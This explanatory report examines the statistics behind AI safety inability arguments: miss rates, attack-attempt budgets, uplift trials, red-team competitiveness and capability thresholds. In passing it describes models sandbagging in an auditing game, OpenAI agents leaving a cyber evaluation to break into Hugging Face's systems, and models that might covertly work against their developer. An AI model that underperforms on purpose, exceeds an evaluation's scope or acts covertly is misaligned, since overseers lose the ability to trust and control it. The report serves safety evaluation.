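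Evaluators can use the same formula to judge how well they know the miss rate. In AISI's auditing game, training on a single demonstration of the right task exposed both of the sandbagging models. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a method that misses up to 78% of sandbaggers. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 20%, researchers would need to test the method on 14 sandbaggers without a miss, and those 14 would have to be typical of the sandbaggers that developers worry about.

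### An attacker with a thousand attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at an attack 0.5% of the time. Evaluators who make 10 attempts will see nothing but failures 95% of the time, and those who make 100 will still see nothing but failures 61% of the time. An attacker with 1,000 independent attempts has this chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.995^1000 = 99.3%

On average, the attacker succeeds five times. An average run in AISI's cyber tests with 50 million tokens cost $10, and at that price the whole campaign would cost about $10,000.

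If the true success rate equals the upper bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluators did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, evaluators have to establish that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.001%. That takes roughly 300,000 attempts without a success, which at $10 each would cost $3 million for one exercise.

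Some attackers get fewer than 1,000 attempts. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can keep trying without anyone noticing. But someone inside a power company's network may lose access after the first clumsy attempt, and someone growing a virus may need weeks for each attempt.

The attempts may also depend on each other, which this time makes the attacker less likely to succeed. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that one attacker in 200 has a set-up that always works and the rest have set-ups that never do. A thousand attempts with the same set-up would then be no more likely to produce a success than one. Evaluators can't tell from a handful of failures whether the attempts are independent.

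### Three successes in ten attempts

A small number of attempts at AISI's 32-step network range, "The Last Ones", could easily have missed a real capability. The model works from a computer with standard hacking tools and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model scouts the network, exploits flaws, steals login details, moves from machine to machine and reverse engineers software. The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, according to McFadyen and colleagues.

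Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. If its true success rate was 30%, every attempt would fail, and the test would miss the capability, 34% of the time with three attempts, 17% with five, and 3% with ten.

But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%, and a model with a 7% success rate would fail all ten attempts about half the time. In May, a newer checkpoint of the model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. That increase could be luck, since two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one never had, and this is further reason to think it had improved.

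Measuring partial progress helps distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. A pass-or-fail score would have given Opus 4.6 the same result as a model that couldn't get past the first step. But an average may not show where individual attempts ended. If they all ended at the same step, one tip or tool might be enough to turn every failure into a success.

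Sometimes a few attempts are enough. In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range called "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end; an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it.

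GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts put a 95% lower bound of 78% on its success rate, by the zero-success formula applied to failures instead of successes. A model with a 78% success rate would fail three attempts in a row only about 1% of the time. But evaluators can't count on such a high rate when planning a test, because they don't know beforehand whether a capable model would succeed nearly always or three times in ten. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

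The results also need some discounting. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the router's configuration let a model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The range also had no security staff or AI system responding to the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. These advantages make a success less impressive. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had them too, its failures are stronger evidence of a limit than they would have been on the range AISI meant to build.

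The most realistic exercises tend to get the fewest attempts because they take so long. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A hundred such runs would cost about $17,000, and if they all failed, the upper bound on the success rate would still be 3%.

### Counting the best of several attempts

Developers can report a model's average result over several attempts or its best one, and the choice can change the score a great deal. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* gives the example of Google DeepMind's only test of AI research and development. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow the same model several attempts and got about 0.72. If the model had had a 0.15 chance of success on every task, eight independent attempts at each would have raised its score to about 0.73.

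The best of several attempts is the right measure when a user can recognise a good result, as an attacker breaking into a server usually can. The average is more appropriate when the user can't, as with a novice choosing among ten laboratory protocols. Human baselines have to follow the same rule, since a person's best result would also improve with more attempts.

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved to pass much more often. The reasoning is sound, but ten tries are too few to detect such a model reliably on any one task, since it would fail all ten 35% of the time. Evaluators need 29 tries to catch it 95% of the time. Stein-Perlman says OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks in 2025, and with one attempt evaluators would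 miss such a model 90% of the time.

Evaluators who have already run n attempts, c of them successful, can estimate how often the best of k attempts would succeed without running any more:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts, the formula gives a 71% chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. Rescoring can therefore reveal an ability that appeared occasionally, but if c is zero, the formula gives zero for every k up to n.

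### Estimating success rates too small to observe

Nobody can run 300,000 attempts at a long exercise, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a success rate without seeing any successes. Phuong and colleagues proposed two in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

In the milestone method, evaluators divide a task into stages and test each one separately, starting the model with the earlier stages already completed. They then multiply the success rates to estimate how often the model would complete the whole task. A model that passes each of four stages 10% of the time would complete the task about once in 10,000 attempts, too rarely to measure directly.

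The multiplication can turn a small number of failures into a very reassuring figure. On a four-stage task called "Implement paper", two of Google's early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every stage. From each model's 40 failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated that the probability of completing the task was below 1 in 2,700, with 97.5% credibility. Evaluators using the zero-success formula would need nearly 10,000 failed attempts at the whole task to get a comparable bound.

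The figure holds only if every successful attempt goes through those stages in that order. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested milestone estimates on ten multi-step tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, by comparing them with the success rates over 100 attempts at each whole task. When they counted an attempt as successful only if the model also got every intermediate answer right, in order, the true rate fell within the estimate's interval for all but one task.

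When Højmark and colleagues counted any attempt that reached the right final answer, the true rate lay outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks. The method consistently underestimated the rate because the models had found other ways to the answer. The researchers had chosen tasks whose stages follow one another closely, so they expect the error to grow on more complex tasks, such as debugging a large program, where several starting points may work. Like a proxy task that an attacker can bypass, the method makes a capable model look safer than it is.

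Phuong and colleagues intended their other method, expert best-of-N, for tasks on which a model fails even the individual stages. At each step, the model produces several possible actions, and evaluators rank them by how likely the model was to choose them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the model needed. If i is the position of the chosen action at each step, the estimated probability of success without help is the product over all steps of:

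1 / (i(i + 1))

Højmark and colleagues identify a flaw in this formula. Even when the model needs no help because the expert accepts its first choice, i equals 1 and the factor is only ½. After ten such steps, the estimate is 1 in 1,024 for a model that might have succeeded every time. In their experiments, the estimates showed little relation to the true success rates and were always too low. They conclude that the method is unreliable for decisions about safety.

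Even a correct estimate for one attempt doesn't settle how much an attacker could achieve over many. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the answer depends on what a failure costs. Let the task have k stages, let p be the small probability of passing any one of them, and let B be the number of attempts at individual stages. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the probability of completing the task is approximately:

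Bp^k

If the attacker keeps all progress and only has to repeat the failed stage, it is approximately:

(Bp)^k / k!

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first expression and, with four stages, multiplies it by 16 in the second.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to the record of ten failures at each of four stages. They calculate how many attempts an attacker could make before the record no longer supports 97.5% confidence that the overall chance of success is at most 1%. The answer is 185 if each failure sends the attacker back to the start, which is roughly what happens when defenders throw an intruder out after every mistake. It is only 10 if the attacker keeps its progress, as an intruder with a foothold in the network roughly does. The same 40 failures could therefore be fairly reassuring about the first kind of attack but hardly at all about the second.

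The calculation assumes that no route avoids the stages and that the model is never more likely to pass a stage in a real attack than it was in the test. The second assumption has to hold after every possible sequence of earlier events, not just on average. For example, suppose attackers with the right tool always pass both stages of a two-stage attack, and attackers without it always fail both. If 10% of attackers have the tool, each stage taken separately has a success rate of 10%, and multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but the true probability of completing both stages is 10%.

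Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take another approach and extrapolate from small probabilities that they can measure. They send a model many different requests for dangerous information and calculate how likely each one is to produce a harmful answer, even if it never does so in the test. The overall risk from n requests, each answered once, is then:

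1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these top probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. They transform each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line to forecast the top probabilities for a much larger number of requests.

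The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the most dangerous one among 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time. The average error corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off.

The method has a more basic limit as evidence of inability, because it predicts how often a model will give a harmful answer, which depends on its refusals as well as its knowledge. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular sentence, although the model could have given the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues assume that real requests resemble the test requests, but an attacker may change tactics after seeing what fails. In principle, evaluators could use the same approach on success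 rates in hacking exercises, but to fit the line they would need enough exercises with a measurable chance of success, which a record of only failures doesn't provide.

### When people do no better with AI

In a human uplift trial, the equivalent of a failed test is a null result, in which people with the AI system do no better than people without it, or the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Two of the best-known null results date from 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, and Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI each studied whether language models helped people plan biological attacks. Neither team found a statistically significant improvement.

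Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, class both as studies of text-based planning and information retrieval. The two studies' results therefore rule out, at most, a large improvement in people's written work with the models of that time. They can't rule out an improvement in laboratory work, because the participants did none. The reassurance was also brief, since by 2025, as Stein-Perlman reports, OpenAI was saying that several of its biology tests indicated that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

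A later trial of computer-based tasks found a large effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is an increase by a factor of about 3.4, although the paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, which is an odds ratio. The largest gain was on a coding task, where the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On long written answers about virology, people with the models did no better than people without them.

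Hong and colleagues tested whether such help carries over to a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and gave no instructions beyond safety training and the goal of each task. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

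The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

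The interval is so wide because almost everybody failed. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. In the terms used for models, its miss rate for an effect of that size was 64%.

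The updating formula shows how little such a result should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect, and that the trial had a 5% chance of finding an effect if there was none. After the null result, the probability of a doubling falls from 50% to about 40%. If the alternative to no effect were instead a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, its probability would fall from 50% to about 22%. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

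Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks, including measuring small volumes of liquid. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one. But other results also suggest that AI helps. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

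Given the trial's results, an average uplift of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models on such tasks. An uplift of 1.5 or 2 times is still quite possible, and whether that would be dangerous depends on the developer's pass mark.

Some people might also get more out of the same models. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, though heavier users didn't do noticeably better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues think that novices may struggle to spot wrong answers or ask the right follow-up questions, which would be less of a problem for a trained biologist. They caution against using their results to estimate the worst case, or what people could do with models connected to better tools. The trial also didn't test how much AI would help with obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory,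 or combining the tasks into one continuous project, all of which an attacker would have to do.

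## Whether the red team matches real attackers, and for how long

Repeated failures in testing are evidence that a real attack would also fail, but only if real attackers couldn't get more out of the model than the evaluators did. The last step of the inability argument is therefore the claim that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with the people and AI systems it stands in for. The red team has to find strategies as good as theirs and bring out at least as much of the model's ability when it tests those strategies. It also has to keep up, because attackers can keep improving their methods for as long as the model is in use.

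### A hundred contractors against a lone attacker

Clymer's essay for Redwood Research describes this kind of red teaming as a substitution, in which the developer replaces attackers it can't observe with a team at least as dangerous. He thinks that as long as the model and the tools around it stay the same, the developer only needs to compare the two groups' labour and skill to check the substitution. His example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone terrorists. The team probably has more people than there are likely lone terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get the model to help with an attack, a lone terrorist is unlikely to succeed.

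The comparison works best when an attack requires general skills and a lot of effort, and is weaker when success depends on rare knowledge. A hundred good programmers may know less about a particular substation than one engineer who used to run it. A developer therefore has to compare its team with the most capable attacker in the risk model, not the average one.

The red team's working time matters too, and tests before release are often short. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and ran five tasks in that time to judge how much the model could speed up AI research. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biology assessment that began on 26 October, with preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November.

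One hundred contractors working eight hours a day for 10 days put in 8,000 hours. A million users match that total in about half a minute each. Hardly any of those users want to cause harm, but any of them may discover a useful trick and publish it.

### Opponents the red team can't match

A state can employ more people than a private red team can, and for longer. It may also hold data that no contractor has seen, such as results from an old weapons programme or software flaws it has kept secret. Fine-tuning a model on such data could give it abilities that a red team working from public sources would not see. The state needs the model's weights to do this freely, so the threat depends largely on whether the developer publishes them or fails to protect them.

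The developer can respond by narrowing its claim. Goemans and colleagues try to rule out that the model would help a technical non-expert, whom a red team can plausibly match. The narrower claim doesn't cover how much the model would help a state, although a state with its own experts may need less help.

Clymer accepts that his 100 contractors are less capable than the whole open-source community. But he thinks they can still match a lone terrorist, because the community publishes its methods and the contractors can read the same papers as the terrorist. This holds only if the contractors test again after each important publication. A terrorist can download a better scaffold the day it is released, while the developer's latest results still come from the old one.

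The community's size also gives it an advantage when a discovery depends partly on luck. Suppose each group working on a model has an independent 1% chance of finding a scaffold that makes it dangerous. A red team divided into 10 groups has about a 10% chance of finding one, but at least one of 1,000 outside groups almost certainly will.

The model may also plan better than the red team's members do. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing its planning ability and, if it does poorly, arguing that it wouldn't devise strategies the team had missed. But the first inability argument then depends on a second, which has its own proxy tasks and its own miss rate.

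Large groups of AI systems are even harder to assess. Clymer and colleagues note that many systems sharing insights might develop a bioweapon that none could develop alone. They propose measuring how the quality of the systems' research changes as the number of systems grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went outside the cyber evaluation they were given and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up test built from that evaluation's hardest tasks, with decoy targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This shows that the two models tend to behave differently, but it leaves open whether Astra could have found the same routes.

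### Why a finding goes out of date

A model's abilities can grow even if nobody changes its weights. Clymer and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which substantially increased what language models could do by having them reason in writing before answering. A red team that tested a model before somebody thought of this technique would have underestimated the model's abilities. Clymer and colleagues doubt that any red team will find the best scaffold for a given task.

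Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, show how much the software around a model can contribute. They placed a small model that runs on consumer hardware in a pipeline that searched a program's code for suspicious patterns, drew on a hand-made collection of exploits and checked for crashes. The pipeline found all nine weaknesses planted in the program. Without the hand-made components, the model found none that passed the crash check, though it cited the right line of code for two.

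Most of that ability evidently came from the pipeline, so the result doesn't show that small models are dangerous hackers. An evaluator would also want to count the weaknesses the pipeline finds without a model. If it finds only a few, the model adds something that a test of the model alone would miss.

A system that learns during use can gain dangerous capabilities it lacked when tested, even if attackers do nothing to improve it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that can't develop biological weapons when its developer tests it, but works out the missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

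The model that evaluators test may also differ from the one the developer releases. During SecureBio's assessment, OpenAI supplied an updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra because an earlier one rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. The update was meant to address refusals, so the findings about ability may well carry over. In another case, the difference made the test more cautious. According to the commentator thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model.

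### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the tests whenever attackers' methods improve. Clymer suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short, stable periods, each with its own evaluation. If a new scaffold makes the model dangerous, the developer can restrict or withdraw it.

Developers can withdraw a hosted model quickly. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers. Riegler and colleagues report that the government lifted the order about three weeks later, on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards. The dispute concerned a way around those safeguards, but a developer could disable a hosted model in the same way if an inability argument failed.

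Withdrawing an AI system can't take back what users have already obtained from it, such as a working set of instructions. The original finding therefore has to allow for whatever attackers could gain before the next test, and for the time the developer needs to notice and respond.

Nobody can withdraw released weights. People with a copy can fine-tune it, connect it to new tools and run it with a larger budget years later, and so can anyone who steals the weights of a hosted model. The developer would need a finding that holds for every method anyone invents while copies remain useful. Clymer thinks a developer probably can't assemble a team that stands in for the entire machine learning research community.

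The inability argument is meant to show that a system would be harmless even if its developer published the weights. Clymer and colleagues allow developers to support the claim of continued inability by monitoring a system after release, but they note that this works only while the weights are secure. A developer who relies on monitoring therefore depends on the security that the argument was meant to make unnecessary. The alternative is to forecast how capable the system could become, for instance from the relationship between training compute and ability, and to show that it would still not be capable enough to be dangerous.

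### Measuring the distance to danger

Clymer and colleagues call that shortfall a margin of safety. To measure it, evaluators test easier versions of the dangerous task and some of its component steps, find the hardest ones the model can do, and estimate how far these are from the real attack. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, a language model from 2019, unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they find it hard to rule out that later changes, such as better scaffolds, will make AI systems dangerous, so they want developers to show a large margin.

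To test whether a model could attack a power grid, evaluators might first give it a known flaw and ask it to write an exploit. Later tasks would require it to find the flaw itself, then to move through a small practice network, and finally to carry out a complete attack that ends with operating a simulated control system. A model that fails the first task has a wider safety margin than one that fails only when it reaches the controls, although both fail the final task.

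It is hard to tell from the number of steps a model completes how close it is to completing a whole attack. On AISI's 32-step corporate network, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged only six more and sometimes did. A developer would have been wrong to conclude from Opus 4.6's average that it was only halfway to being dangerous.

If evaluators measure ability by the length of task a model can complete, they can estimate how long a margin will last. Let h be the longest task the model completes reliably in testing, in hours of skilled human work, and H the length at which it would become dangerous. Suppose attackers can immediately achieve b doublings of h through better elicitation than the evaluators used, and new methods add r doublings a year. The margin then lasts for this many years:

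t = (log₂(H/h) − b) / r

If h is 1 hour and H is 16 hours, the model is four doublings below H. With r at two doublings a year and no shortfall in elicitation, the margin lasts two years. But in AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget alone lengthened the best models' horizon about sevenfold, which is nearly three doublings. If the evaluators had used the small budget and attackers could afford the large one, the margin would shrink to about seven months.

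The formula assumes that progress is smooth and that danger depends only on length. Either assumption could be wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly as models grow as a limitation of its risk assessment.

Graded tests of component skills can supply some of the missing detail. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three that OpenAI treats as exploratory. In the first, which is based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. In the second, the model invents methods for prediction tasks in computational biology and receives separate scores for accuracy and novelty. The third measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on three harmless organisms. Evaluators could track such scores from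 one model to the next, but to turn them into a margin they also need to know what score would indicate a dangerous capability.

### What post-training adds

In 2024 METR made an early attempt to find out how large a margin should be. The margin was meant to cover improvements that the developer might make before the next round of tests and that outsiders might make, particularly if they stole the weights. METR collected 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, difficult factual questions and two very easy hacking exercises. It ran a series of increasingly sophisticated agents built on GPT-4, allowing 500,000 tokens per task.

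| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model, before post-training | Simple, with an example in the prompt | 5% (±2) |
| June 2023 version, after OpenAI's post-training | Simple | 30% (±6) |
| June 2023 version | METR's most sophisticated | 38% (±6) |

Post-training is the work a developer does on a model after its main training, such as teaching it to follow instructions. OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points before rounding, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

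METR's own work raised the success rate by 8 percentage points. Its best scaffold included tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. At every step the model proposed eight actions, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. The gain wasn't statistically significant. If the two success rates are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points.

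METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before they test it. It also concluded, tentatively, that large further gains appear hard to get after competent fine-tuning. As a rough illustration, suppose a model scores 2% on a dangerous task with a pass mark of 10%, and post-training multiplies its odds of success by the same factor as in METR's experiment. If the model had already had competent post-training when it was tested, further improvements would raise its score to about 3%. If evaluators had tested the raw model, OpenAI's post-training would raise its score to about 14%, which is above the pass mark.

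Nobody knows whether the odds would grow in the same way on a dangerous task. METR says its figures may be too high because it chose tasks it expected to be suitably difficult and spent only a day or two trying to get better results from the raw model. It says they may also be too low because OpenAI may have done less to improve its models at dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for easy gains. In addition, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, and it never trained the agent on human demonstrations.

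The experiment is also dated. METR's agents stopped improving before they reached 500,000 tokens, so a bigger token budget would have added little. The recent models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million, so attackers today can get better results by using more tokens, which barely helped with GPT-4.

Later estimates vary widely. AISI estimates that good elicitation is equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the training compute. AgentFlow, a 2026 project described by Riegler and colleagues, compared scaffolds for the same model on 89 computer-terminal tasks. Success rates ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds. That range includes poor scaffolds as well as good ones, so it overstates what an attacker could gain over a competent red team. If the team had already reached 80%, an attacker could do better by at most 20 percentage points. METR had seen the same effect on a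 smaller scale when two ready-made agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own simple agent.

AgentFlow also used an open-weights model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The search ran for a week on 192 graphics processors, which is more computing power than most lone attackers can get but easily within reach of a state.

Eli and Joel, working with SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, tried to forecast how such gains accumulate over time. They concluded that there wasn't enough data, and they prioritized finding out how well different improvements combine. If a scaffold and a round of fine-tuning each double a model's odds of success, using both might quadruple the odds, or the second might add little because both fix the same weakness. A developer who publishes weights needs to know how improvements combine, since attackers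 can use all of them at once.

### The prediction that inability arguments would fail

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from around the start of 2025. Models were already close to human experts on some of the tests behind these arguments. On questions about correcting laboratory instructions, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75%, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access.

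Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards required for models that reach them. The companies' later conclusions show how accurate the prediction was.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, for help with weapons | Couldn't rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Treated it as reached, as a precaution |
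| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | Treated it as reached, as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | Couldn't rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | Judged that the model met it |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1, known biological and chemical weapons | Treated it as reached |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-2, novel biological and chemical weapons | Judged that the model fell short |

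Shlegeris was largely right about what developers would still be willing to claim. By the middle of 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was relying on the argument that its leading model couldn't help a novice with biological weapons, and OpenAI dropped a similar argument for cyberattacks in February 2026. But dropping these arguments didn't mean anyone had shown the models to be dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out the risk. In a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025, novices with access to the leading models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it.

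A precautionary finding shifts the burden of proof. Under an inability argument, the developer has to show that the model falls short of the threshold. If the evidence is too weak to show this, the developer applies the safeguards, whether or not the model has reached the threshold. If it hasn't, users face unnecessary restrictions, but this is usually better than releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

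OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra moved from precaution to demonstration in less than four weeks. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given a general goal.

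By September OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

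These successes show that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. The targets were a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI still had to infer that Astra could do the same in "many" critical systems. But a developer who argued that Astra lacked the ability would now have to explain away working attacks rather than interpret failed attempts.

### Claims that still rest on inability

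Anthropic's judgement that its models fall short of CB-2 is among the most important that remain. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had released earlier that month. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

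According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern help to moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and now concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. But a model could give experts a great deal of help without replacing them, so a finding that it falls short of the new threshold is less reassuring than the same finding under the old one.

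Later results show that the margin is shrinking, but not how much is left. In the November 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 that thezvi quotes, people worked with the model on hard biological and chemical research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made frequent errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new its ideas were. Thezvi agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed its mind.

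Repeating such tests for every new model is also slow. In a review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the CB-2 judgement depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic also says its models remain below its upper cyber level, which covers fully autonomous operations with new offensive techniques. It saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop such techniques and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Thezvi reports that Mythos 5.2 has a near-perfect score on ExploitBench, the test on which Astra scored 100%. The two companies' conclusions don't contradict each other, because the models and thresholds differ and OpenAI relied on more than that benchmark. But a developer can't use a near-perfect score on a test to argue that its model lacks the skill being tested.

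In September Anthropic reported that its measures didn't show AI doubling the pace of its development in a sustained way, a claim that lasted only about two months. It initially took the same position on Mythos 5.2. Thezvi objected that the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 recalculations reached 2 or more. The estimate was too close to the threshold to rule out a doubling.

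The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met the threshold. The threshold applies when the company "observes or expects" a specified acceleration, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but it was uncertain.

Anthropic also makes a claim about ability in its case against a different danger, that its own models might secretly work against it. The August *Risk Report* argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they would struggle to carry out harmful plans unnoticed. Thezvi reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at acting covertly than earlier models, though Anthropic does not think the improvement is large enough to invalidate the argument. The *Risk Report* acknowledges that models might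 have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

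## Who sets and marks the test

Developers usually judge their own models, although they have a stake in the answer. Anthropic decided that its models fall short of the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, and OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from tasks the model fails and from weak elicitation, because a low score can spare it extra safeguards and delay.

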